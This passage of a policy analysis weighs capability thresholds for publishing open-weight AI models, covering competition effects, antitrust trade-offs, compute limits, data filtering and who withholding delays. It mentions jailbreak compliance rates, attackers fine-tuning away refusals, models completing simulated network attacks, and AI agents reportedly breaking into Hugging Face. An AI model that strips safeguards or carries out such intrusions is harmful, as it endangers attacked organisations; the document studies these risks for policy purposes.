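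Being first may also give closed developers an advantage that outlasts their technical lead. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in their fifth month, a far higher share than in later groups. They suggest that these customers had a problem no earlier model could solve, built their systems around the first one that could, and then had little reason to move. If a threshold reserves the newest abilities for closed models, their developers will always be the first to offer them. But customers don't always stay, since the most popular model on OpenRouter usually keeps its position for only a few months.

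There is little direct evidence that a strong open model makes closed developers cut their prices. Taboga lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $30 per million output tokens around the time of K3's launch. By September 24 the price was $20, according to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026). OpenAI may have been responding to K3, but Anthropic and Google had also released new models within days of it. Investors seem to have seen K3 as a bigger threat to other Chinese developers than to American ones. Around the launch, shares in Zhipu fell by 35% and MiniMax by 17%, while futures linked to OpenAI fell by 5% and Anthropic by less than 2%. This is weak evidence, because those futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and there was other bad news that week.

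### What could replace the weights

For models above the threshold, a government could try to preserve some of the benefits of open weights without the weights being released. Customers value open weights because they lower prices, reduce dependence on the developer and allow customers to modify the model. None of the main substitutes provides all three benefits.

| Substitute | Lower prices | Independence | Ability to modify | Who decides on access |
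|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access on equal terms | Stops the developer from charging rivals more, but everyone may pay a high price | Some, if a regulator enforces the terms | Only the changes the developer allows | The developer, within the rules |
| Vetted access for researchers and defenders | No | No, because the developer can end it | Yes, if they can work on the weights in a secure facility | Usually the developer |
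| A publicly funded model | Yes, if it is good enough and sold at cost | From the companies, but not from the government | If the government allows it | The government |

Equal terms would require a closed developer to sell access to every qualified customer at the same published prices. This would stop the developer from cutting off a start-up that has become a competitor. The requirement would be hard to enforce because closed developers also sell their own products. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude to companies whose programming tools compete with its own, Claude Code. For the terms to be equal, Anthropic would have to charge Claude Code the same price as those competitors, and a regulator would have to inspect Anthropic's accounts to check.

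A developer that charges every customer the same price can still charge a high one. To lower the price, a government could make the developer license the weights to several secure hosting companies for a fee. The hosts would compete on the cost of running the model, though the price could never fall below the fee. Each additional host would also be another place where someone could steal the weights.

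Safety concerns make equal terms more complicated still. By Anterola and colleagues' rough figures, a model with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview is acceptable only if its developer limits access to vetted customers. The developer would then need the right to refuse customers, and could use it against a competitor while citing safety. A rejected customer should be able to appeal to someone outside the company.

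Vetted access is meant for people whose work benefits others, such as safety researchers and those who defend hospitals from hackers. Some respondents to NTIA argued that protected access for independent researchers could provide much of the research benefit of open weights. That is plausible if the researchers can retrain the model and examine its internal workings, but much less so if they only get a higher limit on ordinary requests. Neither kind of access helps a business that wants a cheaper supplier.

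When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, closed models' safeguards interfered, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own servers, as Manhattan Institute recounts. Defenders could lose options like that if the best models stay closed. Vetted access to a closed model would have worked only if Hugging Face had been approved beforehand or during the attack. A victim also shouldn't need permission from the company whose agents attacked it, in this case OpenAI, so a public body should be able to grant emergency access.

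Today the developer usually chooses who gets vetted access. Anthropic selected the organisations that may use Mythos Preview for defensive work, and the federal testing framework lets developers help choose the trusted partners that get early access. A large bank is more likely to be chosen than a small one, so vetted access could give companies that already dominate an industry better protection than their competitors have.

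A publicly funded model could restrain prices directly if the government offered it at cost. If its capabilities exceeded the threshold, it would have to remain a hosted service, because releasing it would be as dangerous as releasing a private model. The main obstacle is funding. In 2023 the proposed budget for the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for American researchers, was $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. NTIA compares this budget with the more than $7 billion that Meta alone expected to spend on AI chips in 2024.

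With a budget of that size, a public model would probably trail the frontier. It would help with the complaints in the earlier example but do little to lower the price of diagnosing the crash. Open-weight models from private companies already keep prices down for routine work, so a weaker public model would add little as long as companies kept publishing them. It would be more useful if most companies followed Alibaba in holding back their flagships, because hosting companies could still compete to offer the government's below-threshold models.

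## Which competition advocates accept the trade

Any threshold would leave some customers without a downloadable model for the hardest work, which is a loss for people who defend open weights on competition grounds. Some would accept that loss if they got something in return, or if the threshold were very high. The largest group, the companies behind an open letter of July 2026, has not said whether it would accept any threshold.

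### Antitrust protection in return for open weights

The most specific offer came in October 2026 from Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. American AI companies want a safe harbour from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so they can work together against theft and distillation. Under the plan, as summarised in the institute's *New Policy Memo*, a company that claimed this protection would be "obligated to release open-weight models that compete with the Chinese offerings", on a predictable schedule and after independent testing.

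| | Gives | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Capable open-weight models on a schedule | Legal protection when they cooperate on security |
| The government | Some of its power to bring antitrust cases | A regular supply of tested American models |
| Customers | Some protection against collusion between closed developers | Cheaper models to download, and dates to plan around |

The proposal would require companies to publish models below the threshold, while most rules based on capability only permit it. Without a requirement, a company can keep a harmless model closed to protect its sales. The leading American companies rarely publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

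The plan is as much about China as about competition. The Manhattan Institute reports that by April 2026 Chinese developers' models handled more than 45% of weekly tokens on OpenRouter. Among open models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. A schedule alone might not win customers back if American licences stay restrictive.

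The plan's security argument has less to do with misuse than it first appears. Gupta, Fuller and Speer cite government tests in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for American models. That difference matters to a business whose customers might trick its chatbot, but it matters much less for misuse by a determined attacker, who can download an American model and remove the refusals.

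### Why few models would qualify

The models would have to be "strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish", and not endanger the companies' intellectual property. Gupta, Fuller and Speer believe that some models meet these conditions but concede that the range is narrow.

American open models might lead only briefly. UK AISI found the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in hacking, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about 6 to 7 months behind overall. Suppose the frontier advances steadily and an American company publishes a model every six months, each three months behind the frontier at release. The American model would lead for one month if the best Chinese open model stays four months behind the frontier, and for four months if it stays seven months behind. For the rest of each cycle, the best model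 to download would be Chinese. More frequent releases would help, but they would also shorten the time the company has its newest abilities to itself.

The safety test could eliminate the range. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, enough to exceed the threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose. If evaluators adopted that threshold, an American model that matched K3 at hacking would fail, so its developer would have to publish a model as good as K3 at ordinary work but worse at hacking. The Hindustan Times opinion article *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe* recommends roughly this. It calls for the most capable open-weight model in the world, built in America "with the dangerous capabilities stripped out before release". Since programming and hacking skills overlap, removing those capabilities might also make the model worse at programming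 and lose some of the programmers it was supposed to attract.

Cooperation against distillation could widen the range. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers so closely. A model published three months behind the frontier would then still be ahead of Chinese models when its replacement arrived. But each scheduled release would give Chinese developers new American weights to study and build on, so the releases and the cooperation would partly work against each other.

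### Whether the protection is worth the price

Companies won't publish models in exchange for protection they don't think they need, and antitrust officials keep telling them they don't need it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who heads the division now, offered a meeting to any leading developer with a concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. Companies that share technical information about cyber threats already have reassurance in a 2014 government statement. If new guidance gave similar reassurance about distillation, companies could get much of what the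 plan offers without publishing anything.

The companies' own lawyers seem less confident. Just Security reports that employees of some leading developers privately cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason the companies don't cooperate more. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used models that were already public, and Lawfare suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased ones would bring more scrutiny. A cautious company would value a safe harbour in law more than an official's assurance, because the next official may disagree.

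Companies would value the exemption most if it let them agree to slow down. They have approached Congress and regulators for one broad enough to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An exemption that broad would also cost customers the most, because the price of the hardest work depends on competition between closed developers, and they would compete less if they could agree on when to release new models. The anti-monopoly writers Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Their objection is to the exemption, which leaves open whether they would accept a capability threshold without it.

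The plan could also fail because companies evade the obligation. If the law didn't define "capable", a company could claim the safe harbour by publishing a weak model. If the law required a model better than the best Chinese one, the company might have nothing that was both good enough and safe enough. Lawmakers would probably excuse it, but then a company that preferred not to publish would benefit from failing the safety test. Developers usually have an incentive to make their models look safe, but this exemption would give some a reason to make them look dangerous, so evaluators would have to check for both.

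Two other proposals are more modest. *Position* (2025) would require leading developers to release small "analog" versions of their models. That would be easier to comply with and could help safety researchers, but small models would do little to hold down the price of difficult work. *AI Neutrality* (2026), published by Vanderbilt University, would forbid developers to discriminate unreasonably between similar customers in price, speed or quality, and would count the developer's own products as customers. It doesn't depend on open weights, so a start-up that mainly fears unfair treatment could accept closed frontier models on those terms, but one that wants to own its copy of the model could not.

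### Open by default, with a high bar for restriction

The AI Frontiers essay of August 2025 would permit powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that cannot be reduced by less burdensome means. Regulators would have to weigh proven risks against benefits, using evidence that "meets a minimum threshold of confidence". The author rejects "an absolutist commitment to open-sourcing everything" and is willing, if necessary, to require that frontier developers obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and write down the reasons for their decision. Supporters of restrictions would want a similar audit, but they disagree with the author about how bad the findings would have to be before a government could intervene.

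The author fears "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies rent an essential technology from a few companies. A compute threshold near the frontier creates a "regulatory cliff", because a developer that crosses it faces unclear liability. Closed developers can cope with this uncertainty more easily because they control who uses their models and how.

The weakest part of the essay is its treatment of uncertainty. The author argues that risk depends on probability, consequence and "the confidence of those estimates". Suppose a release is equally likely to raise the yearly chance of an attack by two percentage points or not to raise it at all. The average increase is one point, which already reflects the doubt, so halving it again for low confidence would count the same doubt twice. Uncertainty can also be a reason for caution, because a developer can publish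 withheld weights later but can't recall published ones.

The record of false alarms is a better argument. American legislators were alarmed by Meta's first Llama model and by DeepSeek's R1, which gives a regulator some reason to lower the next alarming estimate. Waiting also harms competition in ways that are hard to reverse, because customers who build their systems around a closed model often stay with it.

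Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. Its claim that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages" was reasonable in August 2025, and the laboratory trial with novices that summer found no significant benefit. But by April 2026 closed models were completing simulated attacks on a company network, one of them in six of ten attempts. Someone who holds the essay's position consistently should be closer to accepting a restriction for hacking than for biology.

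Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, took a similar view of NTIA's July 2024 report. In a statement from the group, its senior policy counsel, Nick Garcia, agreed that many of the arguments for restricting weights "are not supported by concrete evidence". He also welcomed the plan to expand the government's capacity to "monitor, evaluate, and flexibly respond". NTIA had left open the option of restricting weights later, so Garcia was endorsing a process that could lead to restrictions, but he did not endorse any particular threshold.

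In March 2024, the Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, asked for common rules for open and closed models. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, concluded that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks and urged officials to describe harms precisely. Common rules could include a capability threshold, but not the lower threshold for open weights that Tse and colleagues recommend. Both groups were writing when open models were further from the frontier, so their judgement of the evidence in 2024 is a poor guide to what they would accept now.

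Another objection, which Abundance Institute (2024) made to NTIA, is that drawing principled lines between open and closed models is "difficult if not impossible" because there could be hundreds of variations. That is a good reason not to write a general definition of openness into law, but a weaker objection to a rule that depends only on whether anyone can download the weights. Some cases would still be awkward, such as a developer that gives the weights to 500 approved companies.

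At least one American developer of open-weight models already tests them against a standard of its own. Before publishing a model called Inkling, Thinking Machines tested it internally, had four independent organisations test it, and fine-tuned it to find out the worst it could do. The company itself judged whether the release would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls a finding that the model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", because a model that is easier to customise or run could also help attackers. A simple capability ranking would miss that risk, for example when a model can run on a laptop.

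### What the industry letter leaves out

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared on July 24, after reports that the government might ban Chinese models. It lists 25 signatories, and by August 3 the list on Microsoft's website had grown to more than 270. The letter contains no capability threshold, and the signatories don't say whether any model would be too dangerous to publish.

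They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that the developer loses control of them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but conclude that the right response "is not to prohibit open weights". To counter misuse, they propose giving defenders models as capable as the attackers' and letting many outside researchers look for flaws. They also favour rigorous testing and protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but don't say who should do the testing, whether it should happen before release, or what should follow if a model does badly. If "demonstrated" means the harm must already have happened, a restriction could stop the next release but not the one that caused the harm.

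In one passage, the signatories recommend "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using efficient, specialised models for everything else. This supports the idea behind the settlement, because if most work doesn't need the frontier, most customers would lose little from a threshold near it. But the signatories also want to keep "the frontier plural", which is harder if the most capable models must all stay closed.

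At least six signatories sell their own closed models: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which makes Grok. They are only about 2% of the list, though counting smaller developers, such as makers of video generators, would raise the share. But the six include most of Anthropic's largest competitors. Meta and Microsoft signed at the start, and the other four joined later.

A company with a closed flagship could sign easily, because the letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish anything. Two days before it appeared, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as united in their wariness of open models. OpenAI signed within days. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that OpenAI had previously accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of its terms. The letter defends distillation as a common technique, though it doesn't defend unlawful copying.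 Other signatories sell alternatives to closed models. Palantir was working with Nvidia on custom open-weight models for government agencies, according to *Cui Bono*. Companies with such different interests could agree on opposing a ban, but they would probably have disagreed about a threshold.

The 179 start-ups that wrote to the administration on July 22 objected more narrowly to losing models because of where those models were made. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* reports that their letter, sent by the Little Tech Association, cited a survey of founders in the network of Y Combinator, a start-up investor. Nearly half of the respondents used open-weight models to power their products. The start-ups could consistently accept a safety test that treated American and Chinese models alike, although a start-up whose product ran on a model that failed would be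 no better off than under a ban.

The Atlantic Council article goes further than either letter. It argues that regulators and prosecutors should focus on "conduct, not code", which means punishing people who misuse a model rather than restricting its publication. That works reasonably well for fraud, where police can catch offenders and courts can order compensation, but badly for a pandemic or for hackers in a country that won't extradite them.

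### Amodei's answer

Amodei replied on July 27 in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. He agreed with the signatories that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He also said that a ban on using Chinese models would protect American AI companies but wouldn't stop attackers, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

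He wants the most capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests of hacking ability, biological risk and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) before release. He also wants testing to determine whether openness adds risk, instead of regulators deciding that in advance. He acknowledges that the answer may change and mentions joint research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that could make open weights safer.

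The post doesn't define "sufficiently capable" or explain what would happen to a model that failed. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn does set out a consequence for failure. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported this. His statement appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the draft as too weak to justify overriding state laws. As with Anthropic's June proposal, this test would be harder for an open-weight model to pass than for a hosted one.

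Amodei's other two measures, keeping powerful chips out of China and stopping industrial-scale distillation, have little to do with a release threshold. The technology writer Masnick (2026), in *open weights*, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting "To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". That is a reasonable description of the chip and distillation measures, but it is unfair to safety testing, which a harmless model would pass. Amodei writes that distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow. If both measures worked, the Chinese models that start-ups can download would be worse, even the harmless ones. Amodei defends the measures as a way to stop authoritarian governments from gaining a military advantage, so a competition advocate could accept his testing rule and still reject them.

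Some critics of the closed companies don't doubt their sincerity. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the views about safety are "very genuinely held". He also thinks commercial considerations matter, since cheaper open models threaten companies that "don't have huge moats". Someone with that view could accept a threshold as long as neither Anthropic nor OpenAI chose it.

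### Whether open weights help defenders

The signatories' main answer to misuse concerns is that open models help defenders. Their best example is Hugging Face, whose security team used GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 break-in to process more than 17,000 records of the attackers' actions. The team reconstructed the intrusion within hours without sending sensitive data outside the company, according to Townhall's *America Won't Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026).

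The case shows that a defender may need a model that doesn't refuse and runs on its own machines, but not that the defender needs a frontier model. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which never completed the simulated attack on a company network, so even the strict threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose would probably have left GLM-5.2 available. Hugging Face's experience is good evidence against banning Chinese models or setting a very low threshold, but weak evidence against a threshold near the frontier.

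The signatories make the stronger claim that defenders need "access to models with comparable capabilities" to those of attackers. The Hugging Face attackers were agents from OpenAI, so a defender limited to weaker open models could have been outmatched. But publishing a model as good as OpenAI's would also have made it available to every other attacker. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

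Which of them is right depends largely on how fast attackers and defenders can act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open model finds a flaw in a popular program, attackers need two weeks to exploit it, and the program's developers publish a fix within one. A company that installs the fix immediately is never exposed, and the release has made it safer. But a hospital that installs the fix 13 weeks after the flaw is found is exposed for 11 weeks, so the same release has left it less safe.

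Organisations vary in how well they deal with security risks. When security agencies warned of major flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, its developers quickly released a patch. Dario Marino, in a City Journal article that the Manhattan Institute circulated, also cites an argument from economic research that the firms most at risk of cyberattack systematically underinvest in defence. He thinks cheap AI tools could help them catch up. That is plausible, but firms that neglect security may be slow to adopt the tools.

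Defenders have a much harder task in biology. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. The first Covid vaccines reached patients in less than a year, but producing and distributing enough for everyone took much longer. No published trial shows that current models can give a novice that much help. If a future model could, letting defenders download it would hardly speed up vaccine manufacture. That supports a stricter threshold for biology than for hacking.

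Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. The tests that institutes now run can't do that, because they mostly measure how much a model helps attackers. Evaluators would also have to give the model to a team of defenders and measure how much sooner the team detects an intrusion or fixes a flaw. Until someone does this, neither the signatories nor Amodei can claim to have settled the question for hacking.

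### Where the line lies, and whether any line is legitimate

Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous a model must be before a government may stop its release. One way to tell whether someone rejects any threshold is to ask what evidence would persuade them that a model should stay closed. The table applies each position to an American open-weight model that completes the simulated company attack once in ten attempts. The last column is an inference from the documents.

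| Position | When a release could be stopped | What would probably happen to this model |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Institute | When a participating company's model fails an independent evaluation | Depends on the evaluator's threshold |
| AI Frontiers | When there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce more cheaply | Published, because one success in ten is weak evidence |
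| Amodei and Anthropic | When a court agrees that the model is dangerous and lacks adequate safeguards | Possibly blocked |
| Atlantic Council | Never, if "conduct, not code" applies to every model | Published, with prosecution of anyone who misuses it |
| The industry letter | Not stated | Unknown |

Better evidence could narrow the wide gaps between the first three positions. If the model succeeded in nine of ten attempts and outside testers repeated the result, the AI Frontiers author would have to take a restriction seriously. If further tests showed that the one success was a fluke, Anthropic would have little reason to object to publication. No test result could change the mind of someone who thinks governments may regulate only what people do with a model.

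Distrust of regulators can look like opposition to any threshold. Mowshowitz describes an early criticism of the FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress that would place duties on the largest developers. The critic accepted that the bill would not end open source but condemned it because the regulator could later move the thresholds. In thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz replies that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while letting people publish any open model regardless of what the government decides. He is right, but the critic's fear is still reasonable. Lawmakers could address it with court review or an expiry date. A critic who would be satisfied with those protections accepts a threshold but wants to limit who can move it.

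Demanding very strong evidence of danger can also amount to refusing the trade. If only an attack that has already happened counts as confident evidence, no government could ever stop the first dangerous release. The AI Frontiers author and the letter's signatories could remove doubt about whether they accept the trade by naming a test result that would be enough. OpenAI named one for its own model in 2025, when a finding that gpt-oss could reach High capability would have counted against publishing it, but a year later it signed a letter that set no such limit.

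## How the rules fare as capabilities rise and other countries release models

Even if everyone agreed on which test results should keep a model closed, the agreement might not last. Models improve every year, training gets cheaper, and developers in other countries can release models that domestic rules forbid.

### Two years under a fixed threshold and a moving one

Epoch AI compares models using a combined index, the Capabilities Index, whose scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by 4 points, it would be about three months behind at that rate.

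A fixed threshold at the open model's present level would stop developers from publishing anything better. A frontier-relative threshold 4 points below the best closed model would let open models improve as fast as closed ones. The table shows both thresholds relative to today's best closed model.

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 0 | +15 | +30 |
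| Best open model, fixed threshold | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Gap under the fixed threshold | 4 | 19 | 34 |
| Best open model, moving threshold | −4 | +11 | +26 |
| Gap under the moving threshold | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A 34-point gap is 1.7 times the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. By then, few customers with difficult work would treat the open model as an alternative. Under the moving threshold, those customers would still have an open alternative, but attackers could download a model 30 points better than today's. If some ability becomes dangerous 10 points above today's closed frontier, closed models reach that level in 8 months and open models in about 11.

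The projection assumes that progress continues at 15 points a year. At 10 points a year, the gap under the fixed threshold would be 24 points after two years, and at 20 points a year it would be 44. The projection also assumes that open developers could keep up if the rule allowed it, and that a regulator sets the fixed threshold at the current level of open models. A threshold 10 points higher would restrict nobody for the first eight months, and the gap after two years would be 24 points.

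Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that the threshold caps the general ability of open models. A rule about hacking or biology would cap only those skills, and open models could keep improving at accounting and translation, provided developers can separate the skills. The second is that every developer obeys. If one foreign developer ignored the fixed threshold and stayed 4 points behind the frontier, after two years anyone could download a model 30 points better than anything domestic developers were allowed to publish.

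### Why a compute limit weakens

A limit on training compute is fixed in operations, but the ability that a developer can get from those operations keeps rising. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, then:

> compute needed after *t* months = compute needed today × ½^(*t*/*h*)

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that *h* was about 8 months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which makes *h* 6 months. The table applies these figures to a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today, the threshold in California's SB 53. The last column shows when a developer could match it with 10²⁵, the European Union's threshold.

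| Halving time | Operations needed in two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 17 months |
| 6 months | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 20 months |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 27 months |
| 14 months | 3 × 10²⁵ | 47 months |

The real uncertainty is even wider than this spread. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted text between 2012 and 2023, so their estimate leaves out later gains from training models to reason and from distillation. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the improvement over that period came from changes that help most at large scale, and that progress for small models was far slower. If that is still true, a limit of 10²⁶ will weaken faster than a much lower one would.

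Kimi K3 shows that a limit on training compute can already miss a capable model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that by October 20 no released Chinese model had reached an estimated 10²⁶ operations, and that the largest training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore have let Moonshot publish K3 without review, although K3 came close to the leading American models on several tests and completed the simulated attack on a company network once.

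Part of the reason is a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they use it a lot. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, so ChinaTalk warns that it makes such models look weaker than they are. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time, and trains on 40 trillion tokens. By the usual formula it needs only 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. (Apart from the total, which is K3's, these numbers are invented.)

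A regulator could keep lowering the limit. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8 months, the regulator would have to cut the limit by about 65% a year to keep the permitted ability constant. A limit of 10²⁶ would fall to 4.4 × 10²⁴ within three years, and many more developers would have to comply, including some whose models posed no danger.

### Taking dangerous knowledge out of the training data

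If a developer could remove only the dangerous abilities, it could publish an otherwise strong model without crossing a hacking or biology threshold. Fine-tuning easily removes a model's refusals, so researchers have tried filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text relevant to biological threats. They then retrained the filtered models, as an attacker might, on up to 300 million tokens of that kind of text. Filtering held up more than ten times as well as existing safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

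The attack in this experiment was fairly weak, though. Retraining a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly nine hours on one high-end chip. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars of computing when it tested gpt-oss. A real attacker might have more trouble finding 300 million tokens of useful text than paying for the chip, but a state weapons programme would have its own documents.

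O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. This limits filtering to knowledge that an attacker can't easily look up. OpenAI's results are consistent with that: it filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, but after further training and with web access, the model still outscored experts on written questions about creating biological threats. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that its own filtering cut a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by about a third.

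Despite these limits, filtering looks more workable for biology than for hacking. The dangerous biological material is a small, recognisable part of the training data, and removing it doesn't make the model less useful to a bank or a law firm. It does make the model less useful to vaccine researchers, but a developer could give them supervised access to the unfiltered model.

Hacking skill is much harder to separate from ordinary programming skill. A developer can remove malware and published exploits from the training data, but models also learn how software breaks from bug reports, patches and code reviews, and they would be worse at programming without that material. A model can also test an attack on a computer and use the results to revise it, so it can rediscover some of what the developer removed. In biology it would need a laboratory to do the same.

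Nobody has shown publicly that filtering works as well at the frontier. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a much stronger model may be able to use textbooks that passed the filter to work out the missing facts. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't make a model that is already available any safer.

### Whom withholding delays

Any rule that keeps a model closed buys time, and the value of that time depends on who has to wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of this. It compares four ways to release a model that both attackers and defenders could use:

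- controlled access, in which the developer keeps the weights;
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release;
- immediate release of the weights with safeguards;
- immediate release with minimal restrictions.

When a developer withholds a model, people look for a substitute. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, may steal the weights, distill the hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or download a comparable foreign model. Ordinary defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer programmers, have fewer of these routes. Commey calls the rates at which the two groups find an adequate substitute λ<sub>S</sub> and λ<sub>D</sub>. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If *q* is how useful the model is to a group, then:

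> ability that release adds after *t* years = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

With the paper's illustrative starting values, the result after one year is:

| | Sophisticated attackers | Ordinary defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of finding a substitute (λ) | 0.95 a year | 0.70 a year |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of having a substitute within a year | 61% | 50% |
| Usefulness of the model (*q*) | 1.10 | 0.95 |
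| Ability that release adds after a year | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The main result is that withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In this case they do, so releasing the model would help defenders slightly more than attackers, even though the model itself is more useful to attackers.

Release can also help attackers more than defenders. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, and the model is equally useful to both, release adds 0.82 to the attackers and only 0.22 to the defenders. Withholding then works as its supporters intend. It also stops most opportunistic attackers, who misuse a model only because it is easy to get and have hardly any other route to one. But if a state already has an equivalent model, withholding does not hinder that state. It can then be worthwhile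 only if the benefits of stopping opportunists and avoiding an irreversible release outweigh what defenders lose.

Foreign releases are one of the routes in Commey's rates, but their effect depends on who may use them. Suppose foreign open-weight models add 2 to both rates. A domestic release would then add about 0.06 to each group after a year, so withholding delays hardly anybody. Now suppose the government also forbids domestic companies to use the foreign models. Attackers ignore the ban, so their figure stays at 0.06, but the defenders' figure returns to 0.47. Withholding the domestic model would then cost defenders about eight times as much ability as it cost attackers. (This extension treats the foreign releases as if each group found them independently, although in reality one release reaches everybody at once.)

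Early access for defenders has a stricter test. It gives them a head start only if they install protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which selected defenders get protection working and τ is the length of the early-access period, the probability of success is:

> μ / (μ + λ<sub>S</sub>) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ<sub>S</sub>)τ))

The starting value of μ is 2.5 a year, or about five months on average. At that rate, a two-week head start works 9% of the time and a three-month one 42%, and no head start works more than about 72% of the time. If attackers find substitutes at 4 a year and μ is 0.5, even a full year works only 11% of the time. Commey therefore wants developers to tie the public release to tested patches and protected systems instead of a date. This is better than a fixed delay, though a developer would need to limit how long it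 waits for the slowest hospital.

The full model also includes the benefits of access (including competition), opportunistic misuse and the loss from being unable to recall the weights. With the starting values, early access followed by release does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and controlled access comes third. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. Controlled access did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and attackers were slow to find substitutes.

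These percentages can't settle any real decision, because Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument and didn't estimate them from data. Controlled access comes out best in 7.7% of cases when the inputs vary over narrow ranges and 32.3% when they vary over wide ones. The paper also assumes at the start that removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. That looks optimistic, because one skilled person can strip the safeguards and post the modified model for everyone else, as people have done with thousands of models on Hugging Face. A lower figure would make immediate release look worse.

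The paper's more useful lesson for a release rule is that capability alone can't determine the right policy. Two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if attackers already have a substitute for only one of them.

### What export controls can reach after publication

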